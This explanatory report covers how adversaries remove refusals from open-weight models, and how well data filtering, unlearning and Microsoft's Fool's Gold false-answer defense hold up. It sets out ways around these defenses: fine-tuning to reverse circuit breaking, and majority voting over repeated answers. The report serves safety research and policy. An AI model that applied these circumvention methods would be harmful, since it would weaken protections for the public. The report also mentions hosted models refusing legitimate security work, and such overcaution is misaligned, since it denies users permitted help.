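A developer who can't stop an adversary from removing a model's refusals can still limit the dangerous knowledge the model reveals afterwards. Developers and researchers have tried filtering dangerous material out of the training data, unlearning (further training that suppresses knowledge a finished model already has), and training a model to give false answers once someone removes its refusals. An adversary needs another source of the missing knowledge to defeat filtering and a way to check the model's answers to defeat falsification. Unlearning is much easier to reverse, often with only a little more training.

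### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens. A program flagged the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest filter discarded all of them. A milder one used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless flagged documents, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

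The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so the researchers dropped the ones that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

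O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 documents about the missing biology, going through the set twice. The models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times the training that the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

This attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $122 at the rental price used earlier. By the formula C = 6ND, the same training would cost about $1,300 for a model with 70 billion weights. An adversary who can pay for 10,000 steps can probably pay for more, so the cost of computing is not the main obstacle.

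Good training data is probably harder to get. WMDP, a set of questions and documents on several subjects, cost more than $200,000 to build. O'Brien and colleagues infer that an adversary might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble suitable material. Real weapons information would probably be harder to collect than the harmless substitutes in WMDP. Teaching a filtered model a whole subject also takes more data than removing refusals, which requires only one harmful question. One well-funded group could still pay for this and publish the retrained model for everyone else.

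The evidence is limited because the models were small, weaker than others of their size, and had not been trained as chatbots. The multiple-choice questions also tested only factual knowledge, which is just part of what a weapons project requires. Larger models might work out some missing facts from the biology that remains, but the study did not test this.

### Supplying the missing facts

An adversary can get around filtering without any training by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they could still read and reason about material that was not in their training data.

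How much this helps an adversary depends on the task. The researchers point out that someone who has already found the abstract could simply read it. But a capable model can compare many papers, explain them to a beginner and apply them to a particular problem. A model with web search could find the papers itself, so filtering protects best when the information is hard to find online.

Adding false information to the training data did not strengthen the protection. The researchers had another model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This seemed to slow later relearning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

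Filtering also cannot replace refusal training. When other teams filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of the training data, some of the resulting models resisted jailbreaks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A filtered model could therefore still write threats or plan a fraud once someone removed its refusals.

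### Hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Removing security data had much less effect on hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with far more training after pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a summary of the company's announcement, reports that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security text in an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the general coding tasks.

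Moonshot then compared this version with one trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model received the source code and a short hint, and succeeded if it made the program run code of the model's choice within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives results for the older Kimi K3 and a rival open-weight model.

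| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them, so more than four fifths of the improvement remained. Most of it must have come from the general coding ability that Moonshot wanted to keep. The comparison is still useful because few developers publish results for the same model with and without a safeguard.

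The released model also performs well in outside tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. No earlier open-weight model had matched Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model that Anthropic released in June 2026, in AISI's cyber tests. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

Fine-tuning could probably restore at least some of the missing 9.5 points, though there appears to be no published test of this. Moonshot made its cuts after pretraining, so the model may still have what it learned about security before then. Public records of software flaws are plentiful, and a training program can check automatically whether an attack on a test machine worked. An adversary would still need to build or obtain suitable training tasks and pay for reinforcement learning on a model with nearly 3 trillion weights. Few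 would bother for such a small gain, since the published model already solves four fifths of the tasks.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that extend the limits of cyber capability. Moonshot did not say that the cuts made the model harmless. The cuts meet its aim if they keep the model behind the best hosted ones, which Moonshot says they do. But an adversary who can't use those hosted models for hacking still gains a great deal from the release.

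### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out of the training data before an expensive training run. A developer can apply unlearning to a finished model, but much of the knowledge it suppresses appears to remain in the weights.

Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, trains a model to keep its internal activity unchanged on ordinary text but make it perpendicular to the original on dangerous text. The second change is made so that later layers can no longer use the dangerous information in the normal way.

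O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied to their unfiltered model. Before any changes to the weights, the two methods worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly ahead on the multiple-choice questions. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not rise.

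This is good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge without erasing it. General encyclopedia articles could hardly have taught the model specialist virology in so little training, and they taught the filtered models none. Evaluators could use the same test when they are unsure whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge. If the model's scores on a dangerous subject rise after fine-tuning on unrelated text, it probably already had the knowledge.

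Unlearning therefore adds little to what an adversary needs. They must have the weights and enough computing power for some fine-tuning, but they need no dangerous data or knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps are usually enough. If each step used as much text as in their attack on the filtered models, 300 steps on a model with 70 billion weights would cost about $40. Fine-tuning can also restore the knowledge by accident, so a company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own documents should test again for dangerous knowledge, as well as for refusals.

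O'Brien and colleagues excluded TAR, the defense that simulates attacks during training, from their comparison because it needs a lot of compute and had done poorly in other teams' tests.

Unlearning is more useful when a developer combines it with filtering. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do. But an adversary who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information defeated every combination in the study.

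### Training a stripped model to give wrong answers

Fool's Gold, a defense that Microsoft published in August 2026, assumes that an adversary will remove the model's refusals. Russinovich trains a model to refuse dangerous requests as usual, but to give many plausible wrong answers once its refusals are removed. The adversary can no longer trust the model's answers, because the wrong ones look much like the right ones.

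During training, a program repeatedly simulates refusal ablation. In simplified form, the first stage looks for weights θ that minimize

D(a(θ)) + R(θ) + λ · K(θ)

Here a(θ) is the model after simulated ablation, and D is low when that model produces the false answers in the training data. R is low when the released model still refuses dangerous requests. K measures how far the released model's predictions on harmless requests have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the weight of K. A typical false answer changes one critical detail of a real one. In a second stage, the ablated model answers each request many times, and training makes it favor wrong answers over usable ones.

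Russinovich showed that behavior can depend on ablation in this way by training Qwen3-14B to begin certain answers with a harmless fixed marker, either under simulated ablation or normally. After training under simulated ablation, the marker appeared in 0.55% of the released model's answers and 99.98% of the ablated model's. After normal training, it appeared in 78.31% of answers before ablation and 0.14% after. An adversary who removes refusals can therefore switch on behavior that tests of the released model would almost never show.

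The main tests covered eight models and requests about chemical and biological hazards. A judge model looked for fatal flaws, meaning errors that would make a procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. Models stripped of their safety behavior make such errors even without the defense, so the right comparison is an undefended copy of the same model after ablation.

| Model | Fatal flaws after ablation, undefended | Fatal flaws after ablation, defended |
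|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 20.2% |

All eight models except Qwen3.5-9B met the study's criteria, which required fatal flaws in at least 40% of answers and little change in the released model. The comparison with an undefended copy matters most for gpt-oss-20b. With the defense, 72.6% of its answers had fatal flaws, but so did 45.2% of the undefended copy's, so the defense added only 27 percentage points, compared with 84 for Gemma-4-31B.

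These gains are probably too high. A specialist who checked a sample of verdicts confirmed 85.7% of the fatal flaws, but also found fatal flaws in about 40% of the answers that the judge had passed. If the judge reports a rate m, the specialist would be expected to report about

0.857m + 0.404(1 − m)

Under this formula, every difference between a defended and an undefended model shrinks to about 45% of its original size (0.857 − 0.404 = 0.453). Gemma's gain would fall from 84 points to 38, and gpt-oss-20b's from 27 to 12. Russinovich also concludes that the expert checks roughly halve the gains. The effect still looks real, but the corrections come from one specialist and 140 different answers.

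Common measures of safety removal would not detect the defense's benefit, which appears only when an evaluator checks whether the answers are correct. On a set of StrongREJECT requests about illegal goods and services, the ablated Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with the defense and 0.79 without it. Among the answers that scored at least 0.5, 98% of the defended model's had fatal flaws, compared with 38% of the undefended model's.

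### Recovering correct answers

An adversary can ask the same question many times and keep the details that recur most often. This works when correct details repeat and the errors vary. If 30% of answers give the right value for some quantity and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong values, the right value is the most common. The method fails if 60% of answers give the same wrong value, because that value is then the most common.

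With 64 answers per request, this approach rebuilt a complete correct procedure for 15 of 24 requests on the defended Qwen3.5-27B. The defense makes a single answer from that model unreliable but gives little protection against someone who asks 64 times. On Qwen3-14B, the approach succeeded on 2 of 24 requests with the defense and 18 of 24 without it. In a larger test of the defended Qwen3-14B, the answers agreed strongly enough to support 15 procedures, but 10 of those contained a false critical detail, so agreement between answers was a misleading sign of accuracy on that model.

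Being able to check details helps the adversary more than extra computing does. Someone who could verify every detail, without knowing the right values in advance, would get a complete procedure from Qwen3-14B for 41.7% of requests. The rest would fail because some correct values appeared in none of the 64 answers. In chemistry and biology, checking may take a laboratory, materials and weeks of work, so this could stop many people who can easily strip a model's safety behavior.

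Retraining the model for compliance did not remove the false answers. After GRP-Obliteration, which rewards a model for complying, 53% to 65% of the defended Qwen3-14B's answers still had fatal flaws, compared with 7% to 8% for an undefended copy trained the same way. The training rewarded confident, detailed answers whether or not they were true. Fine-tuning on harmless text lowered the share of answers with fatal flaws from 83% to 42%, but the answers mostly became vaguer, and the share of critical details they stated correctly stayed at about 16%.

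Russinovich had more success fine-tuning the defended model on 100 hazardous answers from a stripped model of another family, without checking whether the answers were correct. Fatal flaws fell to 30%, and the share of correct details rose to 38%, compared with 53% for an undefended model. An adversary with access to such a stripped model could also ask it directly. Fool's Gold should therefore matter most when the defended model contains more knowledge of a dangerous subject than any available stripped model.

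### Ways to avoid the false answers

The defense fails if the public can get an undefended copy of the same model, because an adversary would strip the safety behavior from that copy instead. A developer has to apply Fool's Gold before the first release and keep the original weights secret for as long as the model remains useful to an adversary. All eight models tested were already public, so the method would not protect them, but the results show how it might work on a new model. An upgraded model has a similar weakness if an undefended predecessor is available and nearly as capable.

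Jailbreaks also avoid the false answers, because they leave the weights unchanged. In a test of simple jailbreaks, the defended Qwen3-14B refused only 1.7% of requests, and 18.6% of its answers had fatal flaws, close to the original model's 20.0%. Russinovich treats this as outside the defense's purpose, but an adversary with the weights can choose either method, so making removal less rewarding achieves little when the model is this easy to jailbreak. A developer would need to combine Fool's Gold with refusals that withstand jailbreaks.

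### What legitimate users lose

Vaccine researchers and public health agencies need some of the same biology that filtering removes. They can supply papers in the prompt, which filtered models use well, but this is less convenient than using a model trained on the field. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company running a hosted model could give verified users access to a database of sensitive information. A developer of open-weight models can't separate verified users from others, because everyone downloads the same weights. Standard tests may also miss some of the damage from discarding a twelfth of the training documents.

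Cybersecurity is the hardest case for all of these methods. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, and both depend on general coding ability. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organizations inspect older software that rarely gets a security review. Removing enough knowledge to prevent attacks would probably make the model worse at this work and at programming in general. False answers are also likely to be less effective in hacking than in biology, because an adversary can run an attack on their own machine and see within minutes whether it works. This is still a prediction, because Russinovich built the false-answer defense for chemical and biological hazards and tested it mainly on them.

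Fool's Gold can affect people who have not changed the model. Across seven models, the average score on questions about ordinary laboratory protocols fell by only about 1 point, but the released gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values about 5 points more often than the original. A scientist might not notice such an error until an experiment failed.

### The dangers of deliberate falsehood

A procedure that fails could still cause a fire or poison someone, including people who have nothing to do with the adversary. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models might have made the procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich concludes that safe use would require stronger independent checks on the false answers.

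Many people who use stripped models are not adversaries. They may want fewer unnecessary refusals, or may not know that someone else modified the copy they downloaded. The false answers also spread beyond the subjects used in training. By a corrected measure, 84% of the defended Qwen3-14B's answers to other kinds of harmful requests for procedures had fatal flaws, compared with 21% of the undefended model's. Safety evaluators often remove refusals to find out what a model could teach an adversary, and they could seriously underestimate what the model knows if they tested only the defended version.

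The same technique could let a malicious developer hide misleading behavior that appears only after someone modifies the model. Microsoft has not released any of the defended models, and Russinovich says a release should come with a public warning that modified copies may give confident false answers. The warning would also reach adversaries, who would then know that many answers are false but not which ones.

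## Choosing a form of release and the safeguards that go with it

A developer deciding how to release a model should assume that anyone who gets the weights can also get a version without refusals. Tests support this assumption for nearly every published model, and neither tamper-resistant training nor false answers yet gives a good reason to drop it. The decision then depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing, and on how much of that an adversary could already do with other models. It has four steps:

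1. Assume that someone will remove the model's refusals.
2. Measure what the stripped model can do, after a serious attempt to make it good at harmful tasks.
3. Compare the result with what adversaries can already get elsewhere.
4. Choose between hosting the model, giving selected users limited access and publishing the weights.

The order matters because a developer who has already chosen to publish may test only the version it plans to publish, refusals included.

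### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI followed most of this procedure before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. High is a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

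In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model as an adversary might, using OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods. They assumed the adversary had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They also trained one version to answer biology questions with a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles.

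One biology test shows why evaluators should measure the retrained model rather than the released one. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

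The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model at the time.

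Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved almost nothing. The improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts on their own machines, but someone attacking a live system would risk discovery.

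OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, and the company published the weights.

### What the study left out

METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, although METR counted eight. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six.

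OpenAI's weakest response concerned the threshold for High biological capability. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored slightly below o3, but can't check whether o3 belongs below the High threshold.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval to publish the review. METR reports that it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request and says its conclusions did not change.

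METR also wasn't asked to consider adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the result, which others then develop further. This omission looks more serious now than in 2025. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's coding and its work on long tasks solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. The new model was so much better at exploiting software flaws that Z.ai tested it for safety before publishing the weights. Few adversaries have Z.ai's skill, but the case shows that further training can add a lot to a finished model's abilities.

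Wallace and colleagues give other reasons why their results may understate the danger. Their training sets were small, their software tools were basic, and they did not try putting back the biology text that OpenAI had left out of pretraining. That last omission may not matter much, because OpenAI had only halved some of its biology data, and this had no clear effect on the model's scores. (The filtering that worked in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments was far stricter.)

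### Marginal risk and absolute risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm expected with it minus the harm expected without it. Wallace and colleagues estimated this for gpt-oss by comparing it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the comparison models, so they probably underestimated what an adversary could already get and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

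A hosted model of equal ability is a poor comparison for judging how much risk publishing a model's weights adds, because the hosted model's provider can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. If the only comparable models are hosted ones with good safeguards, publishing the weights adds a lot of risk even when the model doesn't advance the state of the art.

Test scores also leave out price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $1,000, an adversary could attempt 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,570 with V4-Pro. An open-weight model can therefore add risk by being cheaper to use, even if it is no more capable than its predecessors.

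Judging releases only by their marginal risk is seriously flawed because small increases add up, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 3 points higher than the best one already public, and every developer considers 3 points too few to matter. After ten releases, the best public model scores 30 points higher, although no developer took a step it thought dangerous. To prevent this, a developer also needs to set an absolute limit before testing and withhold any model that scores above it, even if the best public model scores almost as high.

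A limit can lose the developer business without protecting anyone if a rival publishes an equivalent model anyway. This concern is largely right for a developer that is catching up. If a model as capable and as cheap is already public, stripped copies of it are probably circulating, and withholding another changes little. The concern is much weaker for a developer whose model would be the most capable one available for download, and that developer's decision matters most.

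### Matching the release to the measurements

Publishing the weights is reasonable if the stripped and retrained model stays below the absolute limit, or if it adds almost nothing to what is already public. A model that exceeds the limit and is more capable than the public models should stay hosted. The developer could also remove some of its dangerous knowledge and measure again. When the measurements are uncertain, hosting is the safer first choice, because the developer can publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are public.

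Limited access suits a model whose dangerous skills are also useful for defense. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Z.ai combined restricted access with open release. In August 2026 it let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, and published the weights about two weeks later. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

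Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai announced systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Most of these protections would not survive the model's publication.

### Safeguards that survive each fallen requirement

The table sets out what happens to a defender's options as each requirement for safety removal falls.

| Requirement that has fallen | Safeguards that lose force | Safeguards that keep it |
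|---|---|---|
| Labeled data (harmful completions) | Deleting public collections of harmful answers; upload checks that look only at answers | Checks on training prompts and rewards; safety tests of the tuned model |
| Any harmful data | Screening training data for dangerous content | Safety tests of the tuned model; checks on customers; separate classifiers on a hosted model |
| Gradients | Tamper-resistant training aimed only at fine-tuning; monitoring of training runs | Separate classifiers on a hosted model; strict filtering of pretraining data |
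| Computing power | Limits on training hardware; reporting thresholds based on training | Checks on people who rent enough chips to run the largest models |
| Skill | Relying on removal being difficult | Monitoring by companies that host stripped models; deletion of public copies, against casual users |

Keeping the weights private belongs in every row of the right-hand column because it works as long as nobody steals them, even if other parts of an attack have become cheap or easy. The rows on data matter mainly to companies that offer fine-tuning services, since most of the safeguards that still work in those rows require control over training or use.

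Filtering doesn't protect refusal, but it leaves the adversary needing specialist data, a requirement that has not fallen nearly as far.

### An individual with a home computer

Someone working alone can download a stripped model with about 8 billion weights and run it where no company can see the requests. Deleting copies from popular sites may delay this person, but the main limit on the harm they can do is the model's ability. A developer of a small open-weight model should therefore put most of its effort into measuring what the stripped version can do. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small models could reach High if progress continues.

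A person who uses a large model on someone else's machines is not limited by their home computer. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated company network, using 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The person may not need to strip the model's safety behavior either. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

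For tasks that need a large model, the host's checks on requests and customers are the best remaining safeguard against an individual. To make a biological weapon, an individual would also need a laboratory and materials, which no model supplies.

### A funded group that rents servers

A group with $1 million resembles the adversary in OpenAI's study. At the rental prices used earlier, that sum would pay for running Kimi K3 continuously for more than two and a half years, so the group could spend most of it on specialists and training data instead. It could strip the safety behavior from any published model and retrain the model for a particular crime. Specialist data might be the hardest thing for it to buy, since Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of theirs took more expertise than a novice would have.

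The developer's choice between hosting a model and publishing it matters most for this group. Saxe argues that the risk of being watched by a provider had helped limit attackers' use of capable models, and that GLM-5.2 removed that risk.

Published models still fail often enough to frustrate such a group. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A group with skilled hackers could step in when the model got stuck, but the test did not measure the effect of such help.

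### A state

Published weights help states without leading AI developers much more than states that have them. A state with such developers can already train models without refusals, while a state without them gets a model that it could not have built and that no foreign company can withdraw. Both can easily afford to remove refusals, and either could probably assemble the data to retrain a filtered model.

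Safeguards against states therefore have to protect something other than refusal. A developer can secure unpublished weights against theft and monitor its hosted service, and defenders can repair the systems that a state is likely to attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows that monitoring can work even against a sophisticated operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and then disrupted, but its records would not have shown spies using downloaded weights.

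### How far open-weight models trail on hacking

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. It matched each open-weight model to an earlier hosted model with similar scores and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short tasks, a gap of 4 months. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a gap of nearly 7 months. AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

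AISI treats the longer simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so they don't show how a model would do against a well-protected company. The results may also understate what open-weight models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them, and a determined adversary would. The estimate covers only hacking and doesn't support a similar conclusion about biology.

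Later results suggest planning for the short end of the range, although they vary with the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent leading models. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. But Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, released four months after Mythos Preview, was also strong at building complete exploits without human help. AISI also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model only about four months older.

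### Using the months in between

After a more capable hosted model is released, defenders have a limited time before an open-weight model catches up. Until then, most attackers who want that level of skill have to get past a provider's safeguards, while defenders with approved access can use the model openly. They can find and fix flaws in their own software and get the fixes installed.

Defenders have little time. Suppose a software company needs one month to find a flaw in its software using the new model, two to fix it and test the fix, and three more before most customers install the update. These six months just fit into a seven-month gap but overrun a four-month gap by two. Defenders should therefore start with the systems that take longest to update, such as hospital equipment, and look for ways to protect those they can't update in time.

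Developers can give defenders more time by granting them access earlier or by releasing weights later. Anthropic gave defenders early access, so they started work before attackers had comparable models. Z.ai waited two weeks to publish its weights, but this added only about a tenth to a four-month gap. A longer delay would help more, provided enough defenders have access during it.

Finding flaws faster may not help if nobody has time to fix them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as when AI's cyber risks started to materialize. He cites reports that emergency responders were strained, though he takes this as a sign the system was working. Funding for the people who fix flaws may do as much good as access to a better model.

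### The case for open weights

Many of the benefits of open weights come from the same loss of developer control that makes them risky. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to an AI company. AISI points out that users also get a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw. A business that has built a product on a hosted model has no such guarantee.

Safety research depends on open weights too. The experiments that found a refusal direction, tested tamper-resistant training and measured how little data an attack needs required access to the models' internals or the freedom to retrain them. Without open-weight models, only the large AI companies and their chosen partners could have done most of this work, and the public might know much less about how easily refusals can be removed.

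Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Open models also usually cost less, and companies can combine and adapt them without asking permission. Limited access can't provide these benefits, because the developer still decides who gets the model and on what terms.

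Defenders have had practical reasons to prefer open weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI after closed models had failed to help. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* similarly reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from its writer's team. Z.ai also argues for open weights on behalf of smaller security teams, which may not qualify for a restricted program.

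People disagree about how far this argument goes. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Better access programs could also meet some of defenders' needs without giving attackers the same model. But those programs have to work in practice, and a provider that refuses legitimate security work strengthens the case for publishing weights.

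The case for releasing weights is strongest when a model stripped of its safety behavior would be no more dangerous than models already public. Withholding the weights of such a model reduces privacy, research and competition and adds very little safety.

### The European Union's compute test

Removing a model's safety behavior takes far less computing power than the EU threshold for people who modify models, which is a third of 10^25 operations. That threshold is based on the assumption that a dangerous modification needs a lot of computing power.

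A far more ambitious adversary would also fall short of the threshold. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, a dollar buys about 10^17 operations, so reaching the threshold would cost about $33 million. The adversary in OpenAI's study had less than $10 million, which was enough in principle to remove refusals and then train the model for biology or hacking. Even a team that got four times as many operations per dollar would need about $8 million to reach the threshold. The test is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is.

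### Governments' controls on release and export

A US executive order of June 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and to develop classified tests of the models' cyber capabilities. The Next Web reported that the framework covered certain closed models but apparently not open ones. The framework therefore depends on companies keeping their weights private. It leaves out the models for which review before release matters most, since nobody can recall published weights.

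China's draft export controls, proposed in October 2026, also depend on controlling access, in this case to technology and expertise inside the country. According to AsiaOne's report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies, exempts those already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls would not affect models that anyone can already download. They could let officials stop a new release, but only if the final rules require developers to apply before publishing weights and officials examine what the model can do once its safety behavior is stripped.

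### Proposals for ablation tests and duties on hosts

Some counterterrorism specialists want developers to try removing their models' refusals before publishing weights, and to disclose the results. If the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable, the specialists suggest a controlled release or no release.

Such a test has to include training as well as ablation, since blocking one method leaves the other. Even then, a good result shows only that these testers could not remove the model's refusals. A more capable person could succeed after the release and share the method, so relying on the result assumes that such skill is still scarce. The test is more useful when it produces a stripped model, which the developer can then examine for dangerous abilities. A rule that considered only whether refusals can be removed would give the same result for almost every model.

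The same specialists propose duties for model-sharing sites, cloud companies and hosts, including checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. The duties on hosts and cloud companies depend on models being expensive to run. Models like Kimi K3 still are, but models that fit on a home computer are not, and better compression will make more models fit. The duties on sharing sites depend instead on users lacking the skill to strip a model themselves.

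A duty to run tests like OpenAI's before publishing weights would still work if the requirements in the table fell, because it would apply while the developer had the only copy. To improve on the gpt-oss study, lawmakers could require published thresholds and let outside reviewers choose the scope of their work. Simulating an adversary with millions of dollars would be too expensive for most universities and small companies, so the duty might apply only to models that approach or exceed the capability of the best ones already public.
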